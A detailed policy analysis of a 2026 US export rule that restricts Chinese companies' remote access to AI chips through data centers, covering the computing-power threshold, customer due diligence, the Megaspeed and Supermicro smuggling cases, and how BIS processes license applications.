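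A provider's ability to show how its chips are used depends on how it rents them out. If it runs the recommendation software itself and the tenant only sends in data, it can see and log what the chips are doing. If it hands over whole servers, it may see little more than power use and network traffic. These give some clues, because serving recommendations involves a continuous stream of small requests that rises and falls with the app's use, whereas training a large model keeps many chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data. But companies also retrain their recommenders regularly, which can look like any other training.

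The best evidence would probably combine a contract that allows only recommendation workloads, software controls that block other programs, and logs that an outside auditor can inspect. A signed promise from the tenant would be much weaker, although BIS has relied on company procedures for remote use before. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access.

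Mixed use is likely to be common, because fewer people watch videos overnight and a company that has paid for chips will want to use the idle ones. Suppose a tenant has 2,000 H100s for recommendations and 500 for language models. The data center supplies 7.9 million TPP and needs no license if the exempt recommendation chips don't count towards the total, but it supplies 39.6 million if they do. Excluding them fits the exemption better, but only if the two groups of chips stay separate. If the tenant can move language model training onto the recommendation chips overnight, the provider would struggle to defend the lower figure.

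### Whether 12 million is the right number

BIS says the requirement is meant to keep advanced chips from being used "at a computing power level" that allows companies to train or run advanced models. This is a reasonable argument for having a threshold, since a threshold exempts small customers, but it would support 6 million or 24 million TPP about as well as 12 million. A fixed threshold will also become less effective as training methods improve, because a tenant just under it will be able to build better models each year with the same TPP.

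In Beijing's first official protest, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures against the remote access controls as a whole, not the threshold in particular, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Earlier disputes suggest which arguments are likely to come up over the threshold. SIA (2025), the trade association of the American chip industry, complained that the AI Diffusion Rule controlled mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". The data center requirement partly addresses that complaint with a size threshold and an exemption for one kind of use, but the country license requirement has neither.

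The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, warned the Commerce Department about "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". It was referring to sales of weaker chips that each fall below the control limits, but the same concern applies to rentals. A Chinese company could hold five contracts of 11 million TPP, each below the limit. Adding up the computing power of linked data centers solves this problem only if the sites are connected.

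The November rule leaves a larger gap inside the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. The rule requires licenses for exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so a sale from Dell to a data center in Texas doesn't trigger it, however much computing power goes to Chinese tenants. This fits poorly with the government's argument that remote access is as dangerous as possession. In the rule's defense, American officials can inspect a site in Texas, or shut it down, far more easily than one in Johor.

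Companies will have to ask BIS how to count computing power, but BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS officials may therefore have to interpret a test that other people designed when they answer companies' questions about reserved capacity and linked sites.

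## Vetting cloud providers, their owners and their tenants

To count the computing power that a data center supplies to Chinese companies, someone has to know which tenants are Chinese. In its summary of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes that data centers, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

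Sellers of advanced chips now have to investigate even customers that show no warning signs. Under BIS's general "Know Your Customer" guidance, exporters of most other goods can rely on what a customer tells them and have to investigate only if there are warning signs. BIS's summary does not list the documents that would make due diligence "robust", so companies have to work this out from older guidance and from cases in which vetting may have failed.

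### Looking for Chinese owners

The license test is based only on headquarters and ultimate parents, but the due diligence that supports it must also cover minority stakes and other forms of control.

Suppose a Beijing investment fund owns 30 percent of a Singapore cloud provider and the Singaporean founders own the rest. The provider is probably not a restricted-country company, because the fund is not its parent, but the server maker still has to find the stake. It would then want to know whether the fund also appoints directors, lends the provider money or brings in most of its customers. Any of these could give the fund more control than its 30 percent stake alone.

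A company owned by one individual in Shanghai is harder to classify. An individual has no headquarters, so the company may have no Chinese parent under the rule, even though its ownership is plainly Chinese. A cautious server maker would ask BIS before shipping to it.

*'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to identify a buyer's parent and headquarters before they ship, and to consider reviewing recent sales and distributor relationships. Identifying the parent can be difficult. In Singapore, for example, anyone can buy a company's list of shareholders and directors from the business registry, but a shareholder on that list may be a nominee who holds the shares for someone else. The register of people who ultimately control a company is closed to the public, so the server maker has to ask the buyer for a copy.

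The law firm Parker Poe (2026) warns that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining ownership data that BIS requires. The warning concerns BIS's Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries, but a server maker tracing a cloud provider's Chinese shareholders could face the same problem. If a buyer cannot lawfully disclose its owners, the server maker's safest choice is not to ship without a license.

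Part 762 of the EAR generally requires the parties to a transaction to keep their records for five years, including contracts, correspondence, notes and financial records. The November rule amends this part, so companies should check the new text before relying on an old retention policy. Dates matter especially for the data center license requirement, which depends on what the shipper knew when it shipped. A server maker would want dated records of the questions it asked, the answers it got and its TPP calculation.

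### What each company can see

Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through server makers, distributors and other partners, rather than directly to the companies that use them, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains. It may therefore have to ask those partners who the final customer is. Because Nvidia supplies all of them, it can add up everything that one cloud provider has bought if they report their customers accurately. Neither Dell nor Supermicro can do this alone. Nvidia can record the results in its "white list" of approved Asian buyers.

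The server maker deals with the buyer and usually knows more about the site, because it has to know where to deliver the machines and its engineers may install and repair them. It can check the buyer's ownership, lease and power supply, but it cannot observe the tenants directly.

Only the cloud provider can check its tenants. It needs to know where each tenant is headquartered and who its ultimate parent is, and it has to ask any reseller for the same information about the reseller's customers. Providers that use the November rule's exemption for recommender systems still have to make these checks. The exemption has reporting and due diligence conditions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

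A cloud provider may be reluctant to give a server maker its tenant list, because its contracts may promise tenants confidentiality and Dell or Supermicro might want to sell to the same tenants. An independent auditor could inspect the list and report only the total for Chinese tenants. This would keep the tenants' names private, but the server maker would have to trust that the auditor was competent and that the provider had disclosed the full list.

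### BIS's warning signs

In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its most detailed advice on vetting buyers of AI chips, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The first column of the table covers all 11 warning signs in the guidance, with some combined or split. The other two columns, which are not from BIS, give evidence that could settle each concern and ways a dishonest buyer might get around it.

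| Warning sign | Useful evidence | How a buyer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, or far more afterwards | Incorporation date, accounts, earlier orders | Buy an older company with a genuine history |
| The address is a home, or the end user's site is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Lease, visit to the office | Rent a small real office |
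| The company is barely visible online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the one in another language | Archived websites, calls to past customers | Build a better website |
| The delivery or installation address is unknown | Data center lease, delivery records | Install the servers there, then move them |
| The customer's headquarters or parent is unknown | Company registers, ownership chart | Use nominee shareholders |
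| The consignee is a freight forwarder, bank or other business with no need for many AI chips | Written statement naming the end user | Name a shell company as the end user |
| The customer shares an address, or nearly does, with a party on a US blacklist | Search of the US government's screening list | Register a new company elsewhere |
| The purchaser's address is in a country that already needs a license | Registration and billing addresses | Buy through a subsidiary in another country |
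| The data center cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | Power contract, site visit | Show the same capacity to several suppliers |
| The cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | Tenant list with each tenant's parent | Rent through resellers or front companies |

The October 2022 signs are the least useful because they fit almost every AI cloud company. The industry has grown enormously since then, so most honest customers have either started buying advanced chips or begun buying many more. A server maker that refused orders because of these signs would have few customers left, so they work better as a reason to check the rest of the list.

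The physical signs are harder to fake. A buyer can set up a website or a company in an afternoon, but building a data center with a large power connection takes years and a lot of money.

Missing or ignoring a sign doesn't in itself break the law, since this is guidance. But BIS warns that exporters may not "self-blind", meaning deliberately avoid learning something to get around a license requirement.

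### Certificates and tenant lists

BIS recommends seven checks for new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside Country Group A:1, a list of mostly US allies. The simpler ones are to look up when the customer was incorporated, trace its owners and ask whether the order fits its business. Before doing business, a supplier should also warn the customer that US export rules apply to the goods.

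The supplier should then ask the buyer for an end-user certificate. BIS suggests that the buyer state who it is, what it will do with the chips, where they will go, and where its headquarters and parent company are. If the buyer is not the end user, it should also give the end user's details. BIS also suggests that a cloud provider attest that it is not giving companies from China or other embargoed countries access to the chips to train AI models. The supplier should check the answers for mistakes, such as a phone number from the wrong country, and treat a refusal to answer as a possible warning sign.

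A certificate written in 2025 is probably inadequate now. It asks about training, while the data center license requirement also covers running finished models and other uses, apart from commercial recommender systems. It also doesn't ask how much computing power the tenants get. A certificate for the November rule would need to include:

- every restricted-country tenant, including those that rent through resellers
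- the TPP available to each and the total across any linked data centers
- how the provider checked each tenant's headquarters and parent
- a promise to tell the supplier before any of this changes.

Certificates are easy to produce and falsify. They mainly serve to put the buyer's account on record, which makes it harder for the buyer to claim a misunderstanding later. Singapore's authorities have treated a false account as a possible crime in itself. In February 2025, they charged three men with fraud by false representation in the case over Dell and Supermicro servers sent to Malaysia.

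A tenant can also deceive an honest cloud provider. A Chinese company might pay a Singaporean startup to rent the chips and hand over the passwords. The startup's contract, company registration and tax number would be genuine. The provider might notice that the startup has three employees and a $50 million bill, that its payments come from a company in Hangzhou, or that its users log in from China. The tenant could hide the logins with a virtual private network, which makes traffic appear to come from another country, but it would find it harder to explain where the money came from.

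### Power supplies and site visits

BIS recommends getting a written statement from the data center confirming that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. It calls visits by the supplier, or by independent certified auditors, a "best practice". It also suggests extra scrutiny for data centers that can run 10 megawatts or more of advanced servers.

A 10-megawatt cutoff is too high for screening under the November rule. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed to pass the threshold of 12 million TPP use roughly 1 megawatt before cooling. Three racks of Blackwell Ultra chips pass it on about 0.4 megawatts. A server maker that looked closely only at sites above 10 megawatts could miss data centers supplying many times the threshold to Chinese tenants.

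Power capacity is most useful for checking whether a buyer can run the servers it orders. If a provider with 5 megawatts orders 20 megawatts of servers, it may be building another site, or it may intend to send the machines elsewhere. The supplier should ask for the construction plans and power contract. But the provider could use the same 20 megawatts to justify orders with Dell, Supermicro and a third supplier, and each would find that its own order fitted. Nvidia's view of total sales would help detect this.

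A site visit proves only that the machines were there that day. Tom's Hardware describes US cases in which smugglers allegedly removed the chips from servers after an inspection. It also describes an accusation that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, set up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia to pass audits before shipping the chips onward.

Operators would find it harder to hide missing servers if inspectors made repeat visits without notice and chose which machines to check from the supplier's shipping records. Suppose one server in ten has disappeared. An inspector who picks 30 serial numbers at random from those records and asks to see the machines has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9^30). If the operator chooses the 30, the chance could be zero. The inspector should also have the servers switched on to read the serial numbers of the chips inside, because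 an empty case may look normal from the outside.

Some governments can help with these checks. Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, according to Fortune (2025). He set up a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its police can investigate a buyer that lied to a supplier, but not a company that has broken only US export law.

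### Checking where a chip is

A remote location check could cover the time between visits. In the simplest version, a trusted computer in a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key built into the hardware. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a computer in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip must be within 500 kilometers. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

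An operator can delay a reply to a location check to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the chip's key. It is easier to avoid the check by keeping the chip off the internet or refusing to install the software. In December 2025, Nvidia described optional software that could show data center operators where their chips were running. An honest operator might turn it on to reassure its supplier. A supplier could also make it a condition of sale and visit the data center if a chip stopped reporting for a long time.

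Location checks work well against chip smuggling, but they don't stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. A chip in Johor passes the check whether its user is a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI company.

### Criminal cases over diverted servers

In November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. In the largest case described by the research group Epoch AI, prosecutors indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a "pass-through entity" that was sending the servers on to China. The authorities also arrested a Supermicro executive. Epoch AI does not describe any charges against Supermicro itself.

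If the charges are true, better questionnaires would not have prevented this, because the accused worked for the company responsible for the vetting and could have told the buyer what to write. A server maker can reduce this risk by having the end user deal directly with compliance staff who don't report to the sales department, and by paying an outside auditor to inspect the site. Nvidia also has reason to check large orders itself, even if a partner has already vetted them.

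Tom's Hardware describes a smaller case from late 2025, in which the Justice Department shut down a network that had allegedly sent tens of millions of dollars' worth of H100 and H200 chips to China using false paperwork and new labels. Relabeling can deceive a customs officer who reads only the box, but someone who switches the machine on can still identify the chips.

Singapore's case over the Dell and Supermicro servers shows how hard it is to track a server after its first delivery. In March 2025, law minister Shanmugam said the authorities did "not know for certain" whether Malaysia was the final destination, Fortune reported. Singapore had to ask Malaysia and the United States for help.

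### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud provider that split off from a Chinese gaming company and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors, according to the New York Times investigation described in Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports $4.6 billion in imports from 2022 to 2025.

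One suspicion is that some of the chips were smuggled into China. The other is that Megaspeed kept them in Malaysia and Indonesia and rented them to Chinese companies, which generally would not have required a license at the time. The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that US officials were examining whether the company was helping Chinese firms get around export restrictions. Neither suspicion has been proved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reports of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of November 11, 2026.

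Megaspeed denies all the allegations and says it complies with US export controls, according to Thairath Online. Nvidia says that its own investigations found no diversion and that Megaspeed is owned and operated entirely outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia also says it inspected Megaspeed's data centers several times and accounted for all the chips.

More than half of the chips that Megaspeed imported were from Nvidia's Blackwell line, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited its data centers, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. An Nvidia official said that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the chips in storage made up the difference. Epoch AI puts the apparent gap between Megaspeed's imports and the chips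 in its Malaysian data centers at tens of thousands of chips. Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, and chips can sit in a warehouse for innocent reasons, such as a late power connection.

According to the Justice Department's statement, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. House Democrats later asked the Commerce Department whether it had halted the inquiry and whether Nvidia had contacted investigators. The Justice Department does not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing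 in its statement.

The "no sell" decision is hard to reconcile with later events. Five months after it, in mid-November 2025, Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that Megaspeed's chips were "where they are supposed to be". Import data reported by Bloomberg also shows another batch of Blackwell chips arriving around then. Resellers may have shipped machines they already had, or Megaspeed may have moved its own servers between countries, so a supplier's decision to stop selling does not necessarily stop deliveries.

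Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 into several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). It found insufficient evidence against Alice Huang on the declarations, according to Koh's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (2026). The authorities said they sought information about Supermicro in 2025 and received little. This may have greatly hindered the investigation, because it is hard to show that a buyer misled a supplier without knowing what the supplier was told. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

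Alice Huang is not related to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

### Which check would have caught it

An ownership check apparently would not have been enough to rule out ties to China. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's ownership and found no Chinese shareholders, but C4ADS describes a "web of ultimate beneficial owners" that may have ties to China. Both could be right if the ties run through nominees, loans or family connections. The November rule refers to indirect ownership and control, which would require a deeper search, but the result might still be ambiguous.

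Anyone checking buyers against BIS's warning signs would have easily flagged Megaspeed. It was a fairly new buyer with Chinese origins and had placed huge orders, and The New York Times found only two people in its Singapore office on a weekday. But BIS did not publish the warning signs until May 2025, when most of Megaspeed's Blackwell chips had probably already arrived.

The German technology site heise online reported in *MSI* that Megaspeed bought many of its chips from Aivres, the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server company on a US trade blacklist. The blacklisting did not extend to Aivres. If the report is right, Nvidia needed to vet the company building the servers as carefully as the company buying them.

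The best check before shipping would have been whether the customer's data centers had enough power for the order. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so every 10,000 chips need about 17 megawatts. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials became suspicious of Megaspeed partly because it had imported more hardware than its disclosed data centers seemed able to hold. Nvidia could have made the same comparison before releasing each order, provided its partners told it where the servers were going.

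After delivery, the most useful check would have been to count every chip by serial number, in warehouses as well as data centers, against every supplier's shipping records. This could have largely settled whether chips were missing. It would not have detected remote rental, because Nvidia would have needed a list of Megaspeed's tenants and their parent companies for that. Under the November rule, both checks would be part of a normal file on a customer of this size. Megaspeed's suppliers would also have to apply for a license for each shipment to Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, so BIS could add up the orders itself.

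## Applying for a license and how BIS decides

After vetting a Malaysian customer, a server maker must submit its findings to BIS in an application filed through SNAP-R, the agency's online licensing system. Officials then handle the application under BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the EAR on processing applications. The November rule amends ten parts of the EAR but leaves Part 750 unchanged. Applicants must answer new questions about tenants and computing power, using the same procedure that exporters of machine tools and lasers already follow.

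### What the application contains

The applicant describes the goods and their end use, and names the purchaser, the ultimate consignee, the end user and any intermediary that will handle the servers. BIS considers how reliable each party is and reviews any intelligence it has. A license covers only the parties and uses described in the application, so a server maker that leaves out a reseller may get a license that doesn't cover the sale.

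Applicants for AI chip licenses also have to report computing power. In the August 2026 text of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked them to enter each item's total TPP, the sum of the TPP of every chip, in block 22(j) of the SNAP-R form. For ten racks of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, that would be 720 chips at 60,000 each, or 43.2 million. The November rule amends the part of the EAR that contains this instruction, so applicants should check the current wording before they file.

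Block 22(j) gives the computing power in the shipment. The 12 million threshold applies to a different figure, the computing power that the data center supplies to restricted-country companies. A provider with no Chinese tenants could order the ten racks and have 43.2 million for the shipment but zero toward the threshold. If the application gave only the shipment figure, officials would have to ask for the other one.

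BIS encourages applicants to support their TPP calculation in a letter of explanation. The letter is also a sensible place to give the total for Chinese tenants and to explain the ownership chart, the end-user certificate and the data center's power contract.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on selling certain chips to China, estimates that the agency's standard application takes 29.7 minutes. That might be enough time to enter the answers, but not to obtain a tenant list from a cloud provider.

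### The 90-day timetable

The review period starts when BIS registers the application by entering it in its processing system. Within nine days, BIS must check the classification and supporting documents and then approve the application, announce that it intends to deny it, return it, ask for missing information or refer it to other departments.

The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application, although they can let BIS handle some kinds alone. Defense has an interest in AI chips because it concentrates on national security and regional stability, the second of which is the legal basis for the country license requirement. State also covers both, while Energy is mainly concerned with nuclear proliferation. The Treasury and the National Security Council, which wrote the November rule, are not regular reviewers, but BIS may refer an application to other departments where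 it thinks this appropriate.

Each department has 30 days to recommend approving the application, with or without conditions, or denying it. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law behind them. If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

When the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A department that loses there can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs, and finally to the President. The time limits add up to exactly 90 days:

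| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks and refers the application | 9 | 9 |
| Departments make their recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee chair decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Review Board decides | 11 | 85 |
| A department may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

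If BIS registered an application on December 7, 2026 and all the departments agreed, the server maker could expect an answer by about January 15. A dispute appealed at every level would reach the President by March 7. Few server orders were likely to get that far, since only the head of a department can appeal to the Review Board or the President. The applicant has one chance to answer objections in person, at an open session of the Operating Committee.

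The 90 days exclude several delays that seem likely for a data center in Southeast Asia. The count can pause while the applicant answers questions or negotiates conditions. It also pauses for a pre-license check, in which US officials verify who the recipient is and whether the application is accurate. If the recipient or its government prevents the check, BIS considers that in its decision.

If BIS would otherwise have to reject the application, it may also ask for a promise from the host government about how the buyer will use the chips. The State Department has ten days to pass on the request, but the EAR can't set a deadline for Malaysia's reply, so a server maker would take a considerable risk by promising its customer delivery on day 91.

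### Staffing and delays

*Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, reports that BIS processed 37,943 license applications in fiscal year 2023, 53 percent more than in 2013. That is about 150 every working day. Over roughly the same period, the number of positions in Export Administration, the side of BIS that handles licensing, went from 217 to 218. Applications per position therefore rose from about 114 to about 174, although some people in those positions write regulations or do other work.

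Most of BIS's new positions went elsewhere. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247, and a new office for the security of communications technology received 104. About 9 percent of all BIS positions were vacant at the end of fiscal year 2024. BIS had told the auditors that it needed more technical experts, but it had not made an agency-wide long-term staffing plan since 2016.

These figures are two to three years old and measure workload, not waiting times. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that members of ISECS, an industry group, had described licenses taking nine months to more than a year. This is weak evidence about chip licenses in late 2026. The account was anecdotal, and the speaker had just mentioned a State Department license, so it may not have been about BIS alone. Still, it shows that exporters didn't regard 90 days as a ceiling.

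The number of new applications may matter less than their difficulty. BIS expected its January rule on chip sales to China to add only about 100 applications a year, which is few compared with 37,943. But an application for a large Malaysian data center could require officials to study hundreds of tenants. BIS's technical contact for the November rule heads a single division that covers AI, computers and telecommunications.

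Reviewers in other departments may also lack information that BIS already has. BIS writes reports on the reliability of foreign buyers, which would help reviewers assess a little-known cloud provider in Johor. According to GAO, BIS kept these reports on a classified website that only a few Defense and Energy staff could open. Energy officials sometimes didn't know a report existed.

Officials told the auditors that they had sometimes recommended denial just to start the dispute process, because BIS would then share more information. The server maker would then wait up to two more weeks, even though nobody had yet found anything wrong with its customer. GAO recommended that the Commerce Department give the other departments easier access to information, and Commerce agreed.

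### Approval, return and denial

An approval often comes with conditions. For a data center with Chinese tenants, BIS might limit how much TPP those tenants can use, require the servers to stay at one address or ask for regular reports. The license holder must tell the buyer and the end user about the conditions that apply to them.

Agencies have disagreed over license conditions. Defense officials identified seven licenses from which they said BIS had removed conditions the Operating Committee had agreed to. BIS told GAO that it had removed conditions from five of them because the conditions repeated the exporter's own assurances or did not apply to the sale, and that it had ultimately imposed conditions on the other two. BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to stop removing such conditions on its own. If Defense accepts a Chinese tenant only because the tenant's computing power is limited, it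 will presumably want that limit in the license.

BIS returns an application without action if the sale needs no license, in which case the server maker can ship. It also does so if the application has a serious defect that BIS can't get corrected. The server maker then has to file again, and BIS treats the filing as a new application, so the 90 days start over. Submitting an incomplete tenant list could therefore delay a server maker longer than completing the list first would have.

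Denial takes longer. Within five days of deciding against an application, BIS must send a notice of its intent to deny. In the notice, BIS has to explain the legal basis, name an official who can discuss the case and describe any changes that would make it reconsider. A cloud provider might, for example, drop one tenant or move the servers to another site. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS tells the applicant otherwise, the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal.

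BIS may revoke an approved license without notice. If the application or its supporting documents contained a false or misleading statement, the license is void from the day BIS issued it. Part 750 makes no exception for an applicant that was itself deceived. If a cloud provider lies about its tenants and Dell repeats the lie in its application, Dell could unknowingly ship without a valid license.

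### The two review policies

The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications under the data center license requirement case by case. Its opening summary of the November rule does not include a review policy for the country license requirement. The EAR's review policies for advanced chips are in § 742.6(b)(10), so an applicant should read the amended version of that paragraph before filing for a shipment to one of the five countries.

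BIS chose those countries because of "an unacceptable risk of diversion", which gives some idea of what an applicant needs to show. A Malaysian provider that rents to local banks, has enough power for the whole order and allows unannounced inspections can address that concern directly. For a provider with large Chinese tenants, the same evidence is not enough, because its supplier also has to justify the tenants.

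A stricter policy applies when a company based in a restricted country buys the chips itself. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS will refuse the license unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. The table combines the policies in the January and November rules for a company based in China.

| How the Chinese company gets computing power | Review policy |
|---|---|
| Imports chips of the H200 class from the United States into China | Case by case, if the exporter makes certain certifications |
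| Imports large Blackwell data center chips, such as the B200, into China | Presumption of denial |
| Has its Malaysian subsidiary buy chips of either kind | Presumption of denial |
| Rents more than 12 million TPP from a data center that a non-Chinese company owns | Case by case |

In the last case, the country license requirement would also cover a data center in Malaysia, but the Chinese company still seems to have a better chance of renting Blackwell chips in Johor than of owning them there. This is hard to reconcile with BIS's argument that remote access should face the same controls as physical shipments. BIS could defend the difference on the grounds that cutting off a cloud tenant is easier than taking back a server the company owns.

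### What "case by case" leaves to officials

Under a case-by-case policy, BIS starts with no presumption of approval or denial. The EAR require it to consider the item, the end use and the reliability of the parties, but don't specify how much weight to give each.

Suppose a Chinese online retailer wants to rent 15 million TPP in Thailand for a customer service chatbot. One official might point out that the use is commercial and the amount is only slightly above the threshold. Another might reply that the retailer could train a different model on the same chips overnight. Both would be applying the policy correctly, and the outcome could depend on which of them found more support in the other departments.

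BIS wrote that the restrictions will "undermine" the ability of these companies to train advanced models on American chips. Supplying a Chinese AI lab with a large training cluster is what the rule is meant to stop, so an application to do so will probably fail without unusual political support. Applications for smaller rentals with a narrow purpose have a better chance, particularly if the provider can control what software the tenant runs.

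Discretion also lets the government become stricter or more lenient without changing the rule. Officials could approve more applications when relations with Beijing improve and fewer during a dispute. This may be convenient for the White House, but it makes a two-year rental contract difficult to price. Applicants will learn more from the first few decisions than from the phrase, if the companies involved make those decisions public.

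### The January 2026 rule as a model

The most useful model BIS has published for an application is its January rule on exports of H200-class chips to China. The rule covers chips with less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H200, at 15,832 TPP, is under the first limit, while Nvidia's large Blackwell data center chips, such as the B200, are over it. If an exporter makes the required certifications, BIS reviews its application case by case instead of presuming denial, but approval is not guaranteed.

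The rule doesn't apply to a Malaysian or Singaporean buyer, but BIS wrote it to address many of the same concerns, including that cloud providers might let the wrong people use the chips. A Southeast Asian applicant could copy some of the certifications but would have little use for others.

| What the January rule requires | Value to a Southeast Asian applicant |
|---|---|
| A description of how the chips' recipient screens its customers | High; it can submit the same document |
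| A list of remote users from eight named places, including China | High, but the list needs to be longer |
| No remote access for military users or blacklisted companies | High; it can put this in tenant contracts |
| No transfer of trained models to undisclosed users without BIS's permission | Fairly high, though it is hard to check |
| A description of the site's physical security | High, because BIS is worried about diversion |
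| Tests by an independent American laboratory before each export | Low for the chips, but useful as a standard for auditors |
| Proof that American customers won't face delays or lose factory capacity | Low; only the chip designer is likely to have the data |

A provider that reused the January form's list of remote users could leave out tenants that count towards the threshold. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked only about users located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, or with an ultimate parent there. The November rule covers Macau and more than 20 arms-embargoed countries.

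The condition on trained models concerns "weights", the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on other chips, so a Chinese tenant could train a model in Malaysia and then use it in China. A cloud provider that rents out whole servers may not be able to see the weights being moved. It can forbid the transfer in a contract, and it might notice an unusually large download, but it can't guarantee that no copy will leave.

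The laboratory tests are meant to confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the exporter claims. That matters for China, where the review policy depends on the chip's performance, but much less for Malaysia, where the bigger question is what happens to the chip after it arrives. Testing in the United States would also be awkward for servers that are assembled in Asia and never pass through America.

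BIS's standards for these laboratories are more useful than the tests, because a server maker could apply the same standards to the auditor who counts servers and checks tenants in Johor. A laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, and no restricted-country company may control it. It can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale. It may test a sample instead of every chip, but it must choose the sample itself.

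An exporter may file its application with a commitment to supply the certificate before the chips ship. A server maker could usefully copy this timing too, by applying while its auditor is still working and offering to hold the shipment until BIS has the report. BIS might prefer to wait for the evidence, but the offer would at least let it begin its review.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that selling H200s to China, as the January rule allows, creates ambiguity and makes enforcement harder. Some of that criticism would also apply to a version of the rule for Southeast Asia. An exporter gets most of its information about remote users from the company receiving the chips, which wants the sale to go through. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate,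 but with the staffing described above, it can't investigate every tenant.

### "No guidance on execution"

Part 750 of the EAR already explained how an application moves through the government, how long each step should take and what an applicant can do about a denial. The EAR also had a formula for TPP and a place to enter it. The export lawyers at Dell and Supermicro would have known all this on the day the rule came out, although a cloud provider that had never dealt with BIS might not have. The cloud executive who told the Financial Times in late November that there was "no guidance on execution" was partly right, but overstated the lack of guidance on procedure.

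The complaint is much stronger about what BIS wants to see. Providers can't learn from general procedure how to count capacity that their tenants share, or when two sites become linked. They also can't learn what evidence would make due diligence "robust", how much use by Chinese companies BIS will accept, or whether certifications like those in the January rule would be enough. Only BIS can settle these questions about the November rule.

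By early December, BIS had posted answers to frequently asked questions online, and these are the first place for a company to look. If the answer isn't there, the rule gives a phone number and email address for general questions and another pair for technical ones. A phone call with an official may help a company prepare its application, but the company would want a written answer before relying on an unusual reading of the threshold.

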